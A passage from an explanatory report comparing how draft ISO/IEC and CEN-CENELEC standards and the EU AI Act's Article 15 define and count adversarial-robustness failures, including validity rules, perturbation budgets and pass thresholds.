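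The draft of Part 3, on statistical tests, that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment measures adversarial robustness as the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation. The clause has no validity check and doesn't state whether inputs that were wrong from the start count. In the example of 100 inputs, the rate could be 60% (54 of 90) or 64% (adding the 10 clean mistakes and dividing by 100). With the validity rules, these rates would be 40% and 46%. Elsewhere, the draft requires testers to set a threshold before the assessment and treats a system as robust if its failure rate is below it. With a threshold of 50%, the example passes only with the validity rules. *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026), the catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, lists the document's February 2026 edition as a draft.

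The EU's AI Act is the most general of these documents. Its rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, require high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. They describe adversarial examples only as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" and set no budget, validity rule or method of counting. The word "mistake" does imply that the new output must be wrong, not just different. Article 15 leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage, and it covers ordinary faults and errors in a different paragraph from attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise separates adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unintended changes in a model's output. A tester needs the unchanged-input control to tell these causes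 apart.

The details are likely to come from a European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a May 2026 draft meant to support the paragraph on attacks. It has clauses on choosing relevant adversarial attacks, designing and running the tests, the attacker's assumed knowledge, and acceptance criteria. A rule for counting successes would belong there. The AI Act's requirements for the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III, which include credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.
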